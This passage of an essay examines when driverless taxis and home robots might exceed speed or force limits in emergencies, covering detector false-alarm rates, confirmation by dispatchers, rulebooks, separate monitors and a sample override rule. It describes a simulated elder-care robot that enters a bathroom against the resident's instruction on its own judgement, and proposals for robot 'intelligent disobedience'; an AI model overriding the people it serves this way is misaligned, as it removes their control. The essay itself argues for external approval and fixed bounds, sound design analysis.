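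Schauer thought that a rule could govern ordinary cases and still give way when the reasons against it are exceptionally strong. For a machine, though, somebody has to decide what counts as exceptionally strong, and leaving this to the software would bring back the errors that the rule was meant to avoid.

Schauer's article *Exceptions* (1991) suggests that an exception is usually just part of a more precise rule. A limit of 50 km/h for everyone except ambulances on emergency calls is as much a rule as a limit of 50 for everyone, and whether lawmakers write it as one clause or two is largely a matter of language. An emergency override can therefore keep most of the advantages of a fixed limit if its conditions are as definite as the limit itself, but it loses them if the condition is as vague as "when there is good reason". Schauer's objection applies fully to software models that researchers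 have built to determine on their own when breaking a rule would be helpful.

### How people judge robots that act or fail to act

Experiments suggest that people blame robots more readily than humans for doing nothing. For *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people in all. Participants read about a runaway train that was about to kill four miners. A repair worker, either a human or a robot, could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one miner instead. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more for not switching it. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, although they generally thought that switching was permissible.

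In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues showed participants pictures of the robot in the story. People judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but judged a humanoid much as they judged a human. A driverless taxi looks more like the mechanical robot, so its maker might expect particular criticism if the taxi stayed at a boundary while a passenger died. A humanoid that injured someone while trying to help might face the harsher judgement that people give humans who act.

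These results are only a rough guide to emergency overrides. In the mine, both outcomes were certain, and the robot had to weigh four lives against one. A speeding taxi carries one patient, who may die anyway, and creates a small chance of harming someone who can't be identified in advance.

People's answers also depend on where they imagine themselves. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reported surveys about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that always protected its passengers. Similarly, people might want their own taxi to speed to hospital but object when somebody else's taxi speeds past their children's school. A company that listened mainly to its customers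 would hear only that they want their own taxi to speed.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people about robots that deceived someone. Participants were most accepting of a care robot that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease to spare her the pain of learning again that her husband was dead. They were much less accepting of a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a visitor. So people don't always expect a robot to follow a norm, at least when breaking it helps the person affected and puts no one else at risk.

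People are more cautious about force. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues described a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants found it less acceptable for a robot nurse to obey than for a human nurse, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's refusal. This pattern held whether the patient lived or died. The study suggests that a good outcome wouldn't excuse a robot that pressed on the chest of someone who had told it to stop. It doesn't count against chest compressions for a person in cardiac arrest, who isn't refusing anything.

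## Can a machine tell a real emergency from a false alarm, and who should confirm it?

Exceeding a limit is justified only if someone is really in danger, and machines often misjudge this. In tests, most machines notice most emergencies but also raise alarms over many harmless scenes. Life-threatening emergencies are so rare that nearly all alarms from even a much better detector would be false. Someone therefore has to check each alarm, which takes time the patient may not have.

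### When a rider stops responding

When a rider stops responding, robotaxi companies usually look through the cabin cameras, speak to the rider and then call 911. Waymo describes its version of this procedure in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Support staff may learn of a medical event from the rider, through the in-car screen or the phone app, or by seeing it themselves. They call 911 if an ambulance needs to come to the car. They typically answer riders' calls within 60 seconds, and every contact leaves a case record.

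This procedure brings help to the car and involves no fast driving. Staff can move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as getting it from a freeway lane onto the shoulder, and only a very short distance at very low speed. A conscious rider can change the destination from the screen, so someone with chest pain could send the car to a hospital in the service area without waiting for approval.

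Most riders who don't respond are asleep, and Austin's emergency crews call them "sleepers". The city estimates that 3% of calls about unresponsive riders lead to a trip to hospital, which would be about three of the 99 calls in Waymo's first nine months there. San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to Austin officials cited by Transport Topics. Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's ambulance service, told the city council in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that most of these riders needed no further treatment. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures on sleeping riders or on medical emergencies during rides, so outsiders can't calculate how often either happens per trip.

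At least two babies have been born in Waymo cars, one in Phoenix and one in San Francisco. In the San Francisco case, the car got to the hospital before emergency services reached it, according to Fortune (2025), and Waymo declined to explain how it had noticed that something was wrong. 6abc's account mentions no change of speed or route. The emergency was easy to confirm because the rider could answer when support staff called.

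Waymo's *What to do after a collision* explains that the car detects a collision and notifies support staff, who review and confirm it. A crash produces a jolt that sensors can measure, but a rider in cardiac arrest may look much like one who is asleep.

Staff or software have to watch the cabin to notice a collapse that nobody reports, which reduces every rider's privacy. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. Riders who would want a camera to detect a heart attack may still object if it could also lead the company to call the police.

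### How well general-purpose models recognise emergencies

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. It seems a natural choice for monitoring a cabin or a living room, because engineers don't have to train a separate detector for each kind of emergency.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested 17 of these models on 100 pairs of computer-generated images. Each pair showed an emergency and a harmless scene that looked similar, for example a person who needs CPR and a class practising CPR on a mannequin. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but also classified 31% to 96% of the harmless scenes as dangerous.

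OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, caught 98 of the 100 emergencies. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 64.5%, which means it also raised about 54 false alarms over the 100 harmless scenes. (The paper's text gives its false-alarm rate as 38%, which doesn't fit the paper's own table.)

All 17 models misjudged the same seven harmless scenes. In 88% to 98% of errors, the models identified the objects correctly but misinterpreted the situation. Four models did about as badly on 25 pairs of real photographs. Choi and colleagues then told four models to answer "dangerous" only if the risk was clear and immediate. This reduced false alarms, but the models missed more real emergencies.

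These results have two limitations. The commercial models tested are now several generations old, and the harmless scenes were deliberately made to look like emergencies. A model watching ordinary rides would raise false alarms far less than 31% of the time, because most riders are sitting up and looking at a phone rather than slumped against the door, which is harder to judge.

In a newer test, two models again raised far too many alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used 355 pairs of construction scenes, in which a worker stood either near an excavator or safely outside its operating zone. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 84.5% of the dangerous scenes but cleared only 25.9% of the safe ones. InternVL3.5 called every scene hazardous. False alarms were almost as common when the worker stood further away, so the models seem to have reacted mainly to a worker and an excavator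 appearing together.

Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), two of three models missed unsafe scenes more often than they raised false alarms. In a test with 60 pairs of images, InternVL3 judged 39 of the unsafe scenes safe and eight of the safe scenes unsafe. For 30 of the 39 scenes it missed, it had correctly answered a question about what the image showed. Engineers therefore can't just assume that a model raises too many false alarms and discount its warnings, because some models miss more hazards instead, and the balance also depends on the test.

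Part of the difficulty is working out from an image how objects relate to each other. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, found that seven models judged laboratory hazards well from a structured written description of the scene but much worse from the image alone. Their method nearly doubled a standard accuracy score on their synthetic images, so this weakness can be reduced.

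The construction and image-pair tests used fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may do much better. But the results still matter, because a car or robot that loses its connection has to rely on a model small enough to run on board.

Models that control robots directly can also register a hazard without responding sensibly to it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) ran three such models on about 1,500 videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm. The models' internal activity changed as the harm approached, though much of the change reflected movement in the picture rather than danger. In most tests, the models' main first response was to move towards the danger. A rescuer might do the same, but nothing suggests that this movement was an attempt to help.

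### Detectors that look for one thing

A detector built for a single condition can be far more reliable if it measures that condition directly. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested software that detects when the pulse at the wrist disappears. It identified 67% of cases simulated by cutting off the blood flow to volunteers' arms. In everyday use, it made one unintended emergency call for every 21.67 years of wear. If those calls were spread evenly over time, the chance of one during a 20-minute ride would be about 1 in 570,000.

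The watch misses a third of cases, but it can call for help without overwhelming the emergency services. A taxi can check a rider's pulse this way only if the rider wears such a watch and lets it communicate with the car.

A microphone needs no contact with the patient. Chan, Rea and colleagues (2019), in *Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, trained software on recordings of 911 calls to recognise the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 97% of the gasps and gave false alarms on at most 0.14% of 2.5-second clips from a sleep laboratory. An hour contains 1,440 such clips, so a rate of 0.14% means about two false alarms an hour.

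Staged tests can make fall detectors for older people look more accurate than they are. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published methods on sensor recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods detected 57% of the falls, a much lower share than they had detected when people acted out falls in laboratories. Newer detectors are probably better, but anyone testing a collapse detector for taxis or homes will also struggle to find recordings of real collapses.

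### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Suppose 1 ride in 100,000 involves a life-threatening emergency, and a detector catches 95% of these emergencies but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other rides. That false-alarm rate is far lower than the vision-language models' rate on lookalike scenes.

In 10 million rides there would be 100 emergencies, and the detector would catch 95. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of nearly 10 million is a large number. Only 95 of about 10,095 alarms, or 0.94%, would be right. The general formula is

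P = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where P is the share of alarms that are right, p is the share of rides with an emergency, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of emergencies it catches) and f is its false-alarm rate.

Waymo reported 450,000 trips a week in January 2026. At that volume, this detector would raise about four true alarms and 450 false ones every week. Even if it caught every emergency, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 9%.

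The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and the companies have the data that could replace it. Even if emergencies were ten times as common, more than 90% of the alarms would still be false.

### What a second check adds

A second, independent check helps because it reviews only the 10,095 rides that set off the first alarm. In the table, the second check, like the first, is assumed to detect 95% of real emergencies.

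| False-alarm rate of the second check | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The price is that the second check rejects about five real emergencies that the first had caught.

These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second model using the same camera may be fooled by the same things. In Choi and colleagues' test, seven of the scenes fooled all 17 models. If the second check accepted half of the false alarms, only 1.8% of the remaining alarms would be real emergencies.

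That test is also a better guide to the second check than to the first, because most rides that reach a second check are harmless ones that look like emergencies. The model with the fewest false alarms caught 80% of emergencies and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless scenes. As a second check, it would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 0.9% to only 2.4%.

Speaking to the rider can rule out cardiac arrest if they answer clearly, but silence does little to distinguish a heavy sleeper from a person without a pulse. This may be why so few of Austin's calls ended at a hospital, even though remote assistants had usually looked at the rider and spoken to them first. Breathing is more informative, and Austin's dispatchers already base their response on it. A sensor that measured chest movement would therefore probably add more than another model analyzing the video.

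The accuracy an alarm needs depends on what the machine will do in response. For a stroke patient, the expected gain from speeding was about 24 times the expected loss from crashes. The crash risk is the same whether or not the emergency is real, so speeding does more good than harm only if at least about 4% of alarms are correct. The single detector's alarms are correct far less often than that, and Austin's calls, at 3%, would also fall short. On the most pessimistic crash figures, more than 40% of alarms would have to be correct, and a second check with a 1% false-alarm rate would barely be good enough.

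For a vehicle carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, speeding would save far more lives than it took even if only 1% of alarms were real. A robot needs to be much more certain before it starts chest compressions, because it might injure someone it has misdiagnosed. But a home robot, unlike a taxi, can shake the person by the shoulder to check for a response.

### Who should confirm?

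Four parties could confirm an alarm in a driverless taxi.

| | Delay | Information | Who answers for a mistake | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Seconds | Cameras and other sensors | The manufacturer | Still available |
| The passenger | Seconds, if conscious | Their own symptoms | Hard to hold anyone to account | Still available |
| A remote assistant | Perhaps a minute | A view of the cabin, and the car's position and route | The company | Unavailable |
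| An emergency dispatcher | Longer, because someone must call and explain | Medical questions, and where the ambulances are | The emergency service | Unavailable, unless a phone still works |

The machine responds fastest and monitors continuously, so it is well suited to raising the alarm. If the same software also confirms the alarm, however, there is no second check. A separate sensor with its own software could provide one, but no person would have judged the particular case, and the manufacturer would be responsible for every error in the fleet.

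Passengers can report symptoms no camera shows, such as chest pain, and can cancel a false alarm by saying they are fine. But the passengers in most danger may be unable to answer, and somebody having a stroke may not realise anything is wrong. People may also fake emergencies. A passenger's report is therefore useful evidence, but it is rarely enough on its own to justify putting other people at risk.

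A remote assistant can see the passenger and judge the context, which is where the models did worst. Waiting for the assistant to confirm the emergency causes delay, which matters most in cardiac arrest. If the patient needs driving to hospital, the car can avoid most of that delay by setting off at the legal speed while the assistant checks. On a 10 km trip, driving the first minute at 50 km/h and the rest at 65 km/h takes only about 14 seconds longer than driving the whole way at 65 km/h.

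The opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) argues that remote operators should have defined powers, and that regulators should know which actions an operator can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. These conditions would limit operators to exceptions planned in advance. Waymo's existing case records could provide the log, but an operator who approved speeding would need to record what they saw as well as what they did.

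Unlike anyone in the company, the dispatcher knows how soon an ambulance can arrive, and therefore whether speeding would help at all. Dispatchers also question callers about symptoms every day, although they have to treat doubtful cases as emergencies. In the Swedish drone project, about half of the patients the drone reached first had actually had a cardiac arrest. That proportion is still about 50 times higher than for the single detector in the example. The comparison somewhat overstates the dispatcher's advantage, because people calling about a collapse can often examine the patient, while a remote assistant has only a camera.

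It is probably best to combine them. The software raises the alarm, the remote assistant checks the cabin and tries to get an answer, and the dispatcher joins the same call to decide what help the patient needs. If exceeding a limit is an option, the dispatcher should decide whether to approve it, because they can compare it with sending an ambulance and have no commercial interest in the decision. Dispatchers would need a law or an agreement that gave them this authority.

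A police officer or paramedic beside the car can best confirm an emergency, but must first get into the car. Axios reported that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026, an officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company and got access about 30 seconds later.

### When the connection fails

In a tunnel or during a network failure, only the machine and the passenger are left to confirm an emergency. A large emergency can also leave many cars needing help at once. Transport Topics reports that people had to move more than 60 stranded Waymo cars after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. An earthquake could set off hundreds of alarms just when remote assistants and dispatchers are hardest to reach.

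A taxi that can't get an alarm confirmed should normally stay within its limits. If 99 unconfirmed alarms in 100 are false, speeding in response to all of them would endanger people on the road mostly for riders who are only asleep. The rare real patient may lose a few minutes, which is serious, but the car can drive to a hospital within the speed limit or stop where there are people. Waymo's cars can already play some messages through their outside speakers without help from staff. A message asking passers-by to open the door would bring someone who can shake the rider and check for breathing.

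Waiting for confirmation may be the worse choice for a home robot. If a person has no pulse and the phone line is dead, nobody else is coming to help. The robot can touch the patient, so it could use different sensors to check for a response, breathing and a pulse. If tests showed that these checks rarely failed at the same time, letting the robot confirm the emergency alone would be easier to defend than letting a self-driving taxi do so, because the robot's mistake would endanger only the patient.

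## How could the conditions for exceeding a limit be written?

A planned exception could be written as a short list of conditions and a second, higher limit that the planning software can't change. Engineers already have ways to write rules that conflict, and researchers have made several proposals for when software may break one. Most of this work is about avoiding crashes, so it needs adapting before it can be applied to cases like a sick passenger.

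### Ranking the rules

When a car can't obey all its rules at once, engineers can have it break the least important one, as little as possible. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the car complies fully and rises with the seriousness of the violation. If rules were only pass or fail, a car that had to speed would not be steered toward speeding less. For a 45 km/h limit, they suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. Ten seconds with a peak of 50 km/h would score 50, and ten seconds with a peak of 65 km/h would score 200.

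Engineers then rank the rules. If the ranking is complete, the car compares two possible paths by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ. If a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line, it will cross the line, because avoiding collisions ranks higher.

The ranking can also determine who gets hit. In one experiment, the team tested the planning software with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before hitting the oncoming vehicle. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues therefore want national regulations to set the safety and liability priorities after public debate. Their cars used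 about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

A strict ranking is a poor way to weigh a patient against people on the road. If reaching hospital sooner ranks above avoiding risk to others, the car will accept any risk to save one second. If the order is reversed, it will never speed, because speeding always adds some risk. Rulebooks offer two ways round this, both of which require someone to choose a number. Engineers can give two rules the same rank and add their weighted scores, so that a large gain on one outweighs a small loss on the other. They can also write a rule that ignores small violations, like the team's clearance rule, which scores zero as long as the car stays at least a set distance from an obstacle.

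### Exceptions that defeat a general rule

Lawmakers often write a general rule and then an exception to it. Defeasible logic copies this structure, with general rules that hold unless something defeats them. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a version for traffic law that can express obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A "superiority relation" records which of two conflicting rules wins, and a "defeater" can block a conclusion without establishing the opposite.

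One rule in a taxi's software would prohibit driving above 50 km/h. Another would permit 65 km/h if an emergency dispatcher had approved it, and the superiority relation would rank the permission above the prohibition. A defeater could block the permission if a sensor was faulty. If the engineers forgot to record which rule was superior, the software could derive neither the prohibition nor the permission. They would therefore need to limit the taxi to 50 km/h unless the software derived a permission to go faster.

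Some rules need no written exception because they stop applying when nobody can obey them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers the rule that a car must not hit anyone from behind, which is impossible to obey once a collision is unavoidable. The paper rewrites the rule to forbid deliberately causing such a collision, so the duty no longer applies when the car can't avoid one. A speed limit is different because a taxi carrying a sick passenger can always obey it, so permission to exceed it has to be written into the rule.

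This kind of logic makes decisions easier to check afterwards. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that layers exceptions over base rules, so a monitor can determine whether an exception justified a violation. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) keeps the rules separate from the decision-making software, which may be secret or hard to interpret. A regulator could then amend an exception without rewriting the driving software. The logic can work out what follows if a passenger has had a stroke, but it can't establish that the passenger has had one.

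### Bounds the planning software can't change

A separate monitor can enforce outer bounds whatever commands the planning software sends, as the speed monitor in a robot arm does. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) discusses two sets of bounds for cars. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets minimum distances from other road users and specifies how the car must respond when the gap becomes too small. Nvidia's Safety Force Field moves the car away from unsafe positions and stays active even when the car has the right of way.

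For an emergency override, the monitor would store both the ordinary cap and the higher one. It would switch to the higher cap only after receiving an authenticated approval from outside the car, and would run its own timer. If the planning software mistook a sleeping passenger for a dying one, it couldn't raise the speed by itself. The monitor doesn't check whether the emergency is real, so the approval has to come from somebody who can assess that.

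### Breaking a rule to avoid a collision

D'Amato and colleagues propose four principles based on American law, including the necessity defence.

- Principle 0: the car must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: the car may set aside a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying the rule would probably cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
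- Principle 2A: in all other cases, the car must obey any rule that is explicit, such as a speed limit.
- Principle 2B: where a rule requires judgement, for example because it permits something "when safe to do so", the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable.

One way to turn these principles into software is to define three zones around the car. The outermost is for passengers' comfort. The middle zone covers the minimum distance that the duty of care requires, and it can grow at higher speeds or in bad weather. If the car predicts that something will enter the innermost zone, a collision is imminent.

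Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car on a road with a double yellow line. The software first looks for a lawful path that avoids a collision and keeps the required distance from everyone. If there isn't one, the car may come closer to the pedestrian than the duty of care allows, but not to anybody else. The car may cross the line only if that fails, and the software must predict that the car will be obeying traffic law again, or have reached a safe state, by the end of the planned path. If another car is coming the other way, the self-driving car must brake in its own lane, even if it will hit the pedestrian.

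These principles are precise enough to program, but they don't cover a sick passenger. The cases the paper cites in support of necessity include *People v. Morris*, a 1987 California appeal about reckless driving on the way to a hospital. The judge wrote that a citizen can't be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". But Principle 1 applies only to collisions, so a self-driving car carrying the same patient would have to obey the speed limit.

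Replacing "collision" with "medical emergency" wouldn't be enough. The software plans about ten seconds ahead, and its plan must return to obeying the law within that time, while a drive to hospital takes many minutes. The principles also compare harms only by whether there will be a collision, but speeding a patient to hospital in a taxi means accepting a tiny chance of hitting someone to avoid the patient's likely death or disability. It is unclear whether creating that chance breaches Principle 0.

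Later work has mostly continued to focus on crashes. The 2025 survey gives the example of a car that swerves into the wrong lane to reduce the harm from an unavoidable collision. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) models vehicles that can break road rules, and detects and evaluates the violations. It proposes future work on situations in which a human driver might decide to break a rule, and on linking this legal reasoning to the software that plans the car's path.

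### A publicly set formula

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that explicit rules can't cover every situation on the road, and that training a car on examples won't solve this. Crashes are too rare to provide enough examples, and a car trained this way can't justify what it did. They want governments to define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad each course of action would be. The car would choose the action with the best score.

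Legislators would approve the formula after public consultation and trials in simulation, and would revise it as evidence accumulated. Countries could adopt different formulas, and a car would switch formulas when it crossed a border. Owners couldn't alter the formula. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how strongly the car favoured them, partly because a car on a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

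They apply the idea to speeding and to mounting the pavement, using responses to the Law Commission's first consultation. Some respondents would have let a car speed for at most 5 or 10 seconds, by an amount that depended on the road. That might be long enough to finish overtaking, but it would do almost nothing for a patient, since driving for ten seconds at 65 km/h instead of 50 km/h saves only three seconds. Opponents feared that any tolerance would become the real speed limit.

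The narrow majority who would let a car mount the pavement to avoid a collision saw this as a last resort. Some suggested that the car should first compare the risk of staying on the road with the risk of leaving it. The proposals assumed that the car would move at parking speed, that its sensors could cope with kerbs, surfaces and pedestrians, and that a person, on board or remote, would bring it back onto the road. Reed and colleagues warn that these assumptions may be wrong. They propose that the car use the formula to decide whether and how to mount the pavement.

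No government had written such a formula when they published. The factors they suggest for choosing a speed include collision risk, weather and other road users, but not a passenger's health. They also say it is difficult to decide when the formula should apply. Limiting it to emergencies requires a definition of an emergency, while applying it all the time could let a car exceed any speed limit on an ordinary day for a slightly better score.

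*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a usable formula. Designers decide beforehand which facts about people count, such as being a passenger or a child on foot, and the car uses these facts to balance competing claims to safety. The method explicitly covers cases in which protecting the passenger endangers someone else. But it is meant to fit many moral positions, so someone still has to decide how much a passenger's claim should weigh.

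### A robot that bends rules for someone's benefit

People who work in healthcare sometimes break a rule to help a patient, and Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, studied when others would do the same. They asked 156 people to imagine volunteering at a COVID-19 vaccination centre, where they could take doses reserved for a high-priority group and give them to celebrities, who would persuade others to get vaccinated. On average, participants were willing to postpone 50% of the reserved doses when waiting was a low risk for the people who lost them, 35% when the risk was medium and 22% when it was high. The average share of sceptics that participants wanted the celebrities to persuade was at least 33% in every version.

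Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that software should break a rule only when the harm is low and the gain is high. For example, an autonomous car shouldn't cross a double line just because its passenger is late for work. But the percentages are a weak guide to actual thresholds, because the questions required every participant to accept some rule-breaking.

Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, built this idea into a simulated robot that follows an elderly resident around a home. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. One part of the software checks each possible action against the robot's rules, and another scores the action's effect on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and on the robot's battery. A third part looks up expert opinions on similar cases and can overrule the rules. The designers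 gave wellbeing three times the weight of autonomy.

The study compared this robot with one that always followed its rules and one that added up the benefits of each action. Each step in the simulation represents 30 seconds, and a normal bathroom visit lasts about 20 steps, or 10 minutes.

| What happened | Rule-following robot | Benefit-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident came out after 10 minutes | Stayed out | Stayed out | Stayed out |
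| The resident never came out | Stayed out | Went in at step 271 | Went in at step 43 |
| The resident came out after 20 minutes, unharmed | Stayed out | Stayed out | Went in at step 43 |

If the resident had collapsed, the rule-bending robot would have found them almost two hours before the benefit-adding one. But it also walked in on a resident who was just slow. In another run, the resident had had accidents in the bathroom before, and the robot went in at step 23 even though the visit was of normal length. Ramanayake and Nallur count that as a success, though a resident who had asked for privacy might disagree.

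The robot could only stay outside, go in or go to its charger. A real robot could also knock and ask whether the resident was all right, which would prevent many of these intrusions.

A larger problem is that the robot departs from its rules on its own judgement, so nobody has approved the particular departure. The 2021 paper considers fixed conditions, such as letting a robot override privacy after ten minutes without movement, but rejects them because designers can't foresee every case. But in the bathroom example, a fixed condition would have worked about as well. The robot went in roughly when the visit had lasted one standard deviation longer than average, and engineers could have written that threshold down as a planned exception.

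*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), also set in a home for elderly people, proposes a formal framework for "intelligent disobedience" and lists what a robot would need to use it. The framework could make a robot's reasons for disobeying easier to inspect, but the robot would still have to work out for itself whether to disobey.

### How likely must the emergency be?

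None of these proposals gives a figure for how sure a machine must be before it exceeds a limit. A simple calculation can supply one. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the expected benefit if it is, R the added risk to everyone from exceeding the limit, and C the further cost of a false activation. The risk R is present whether or not the emergency is real, while C arises only if it isn't. Exceeding the limit is worthwhile if

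p × B > R + (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives

p > (R + C) / (B + C)

The table below gives benefits and harms in hours of healthy life. The vehicle examples use the 10 km trip at 65 km/h instead of 50 km/h, with the benefits and crash risks estimated earlier. They assume that a false activation wastes one hour of people's time, which is counted as an hour of healthy life. People who survive a cardiac arrest are assumed to live ten more years. For chest compressions, the benefit is the 12.5-percentage-point difference in survival between patients who did and didn't get CPR from a bystander. Someone who has only fainted is assumed to lose three months of healthy life if given compressions.

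| Case | B | R | C | Emergency must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a stroke patient to hospital | 22 | 0.9 | 1 | 8% |
| The same, with the most pessimistic crash figures | 22 | 9.5 | 1 | 46% |
| The same, with the original crash figures but each death the taxi causes counted ten times | 22 | 9.1 | 1 | 44% |
| Taking a defibrillator to a cardiac arrest | 6,900 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.03% |
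| A home robot giving chest compressions | 11,000 | 0 | 2,200 | 17% |

About 1% of a single detector's alarms are right, which is too low to meet the threshold in any stroke case in the table. A good second check could raise that to 47%, just enough for all of them. The robot's threshold is uncertain because nobody knows how well a home robot would perform chest compressions. If its compressions helped half as much as a bystander's, the emergency would have to be at least 29% likely to justify exceeding the limit.

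Designers should use this formula before deployment to decide which checks an exception requires. If the car did the calculation on the road, it would again be relying on its own judgement. p should come from records of how often similar alarms were right, since a model's confidence estimate can be badly wrong. The rule has to exclude untested speeds, however large the benefit seems, because R is unknown at those speeds.

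### A complete rule for a driverless taxi

The following example is for a taxi on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Its maker has tested it at up to 70 km/h. Lawmakers would first have to authorise the taxi to exceed the limit.

1. Trigger. The taxi's software detects signs of a life-threatening condition that needs hospital treatment, such as a stroke or a stab wound. A remote assistant looks at the passenger, tries to speak to them and agrees that the emergency is probably real.
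2. No faster help. The emergency dispatcher finds that no ambulance or other responder could get the passenger treated sooner, and that the higher speed would save at least two minutes.
3. Authority. The dispatcher approves the override for this trip. The software, the passenger and the taxi company can't approve it.
4. Higher cap. The taxi may drive at up to 65 km/h. It must stay within its operational design domain (ODD), stop at red lights, keep to the ordinary limit near schools and pedestrian crossings, and brake for anyone in its path.
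5. Warning. The taxi uses a light and a sound that the regulator has approved for this purpose. If either fails, the override ends.
6. Time limit. The override ends after ten minutes unless the dispatcher renews it.
7. Return to normal. The taxi slows smoothly to the ordinary limit when the time runs out, the passenger turns out to be well, the assistant or dispatcher cancels the override, a sensor fails, or the connection drops for more than ten seconds. If the passenger still needs treatment, it continues to the hospital at the legal speed.
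8. Record. The company stores what the assistant saw, why the dispatcher approved the override, how fast the taxi drove and any near misses. It obtains the hospital's diagnosis where the law allows, and sends everything to the regulator within three days. The regulator may suspend the exception at any time.

The trigger leaves out cardiac arrest because a taxi without a defibrillator should normally stop where people can start chest compressions. A vehicle bringing a defibrillator would need a separate rule that requires a much lower probability that the emergency is real.

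This exception would apply to few trips. Even on an empty road, driving at 65 km/h instead of 50 km/h saves only about 17 seconds per kilometre, so a taxi would have to be more than 7 km from the hospital to save two minutes. Beyond about 11 km, it would need its approval renewed. In a city with several hospitals, the dispatcher would rarely have a reason to approve the higher speed.

Losing a sensor or the connection ends the override because nobody can then confirm that the higher speed is still justified. D'Amato and colleagues apply the opposite rule to collisions. If a car's sensors fail just after it has predicted a crash, the car must assume that the hazard is still there. Both rules are cautious, because the first stops a vehicle from continuing to speed and the second stops it from ignoring a hazard.

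Engineers could use all three methods to implement the rule. Defeasible logic suits the conditions for approval, because the ordinary limit applies unless all of them are met. The separate monitor would enforce the 65 km/h cap and the ten-minute limit. The planning software would still rank avoiding people above reaching the hospital.

### What changes for a home robot

A home robot that gives chest compressions could use the same structure, but most of the clauses would change. The trigger would require the robot to shake the person and check for a response, normal breathing and a pulse. The condition about faster help would require it to look for anyone nearby who could do the compressions. If the robot could reach a dispatcher, it would need the dispatcher's approval to start. Otherwise, it could start without approval, provided tests had shown its checks to be reliable. The owner could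 refuse compressions in advance.

The higher cap would be a chest compression depth of 5 to 6 cm, with a maximum force as a backup. Both would have to be within the range that the maker had tested and a medical-device regulator had approved. The robot would warn people in the room to keep clear of its arms. It should continue until someone takes over, the patient moves or breathes normally, or a fault makes the robot unsafe. A ten-minute limit would be dangerous, because stopping could kill the patient. When the robot does stop, it would need enough power left to move away without falling on the patient.

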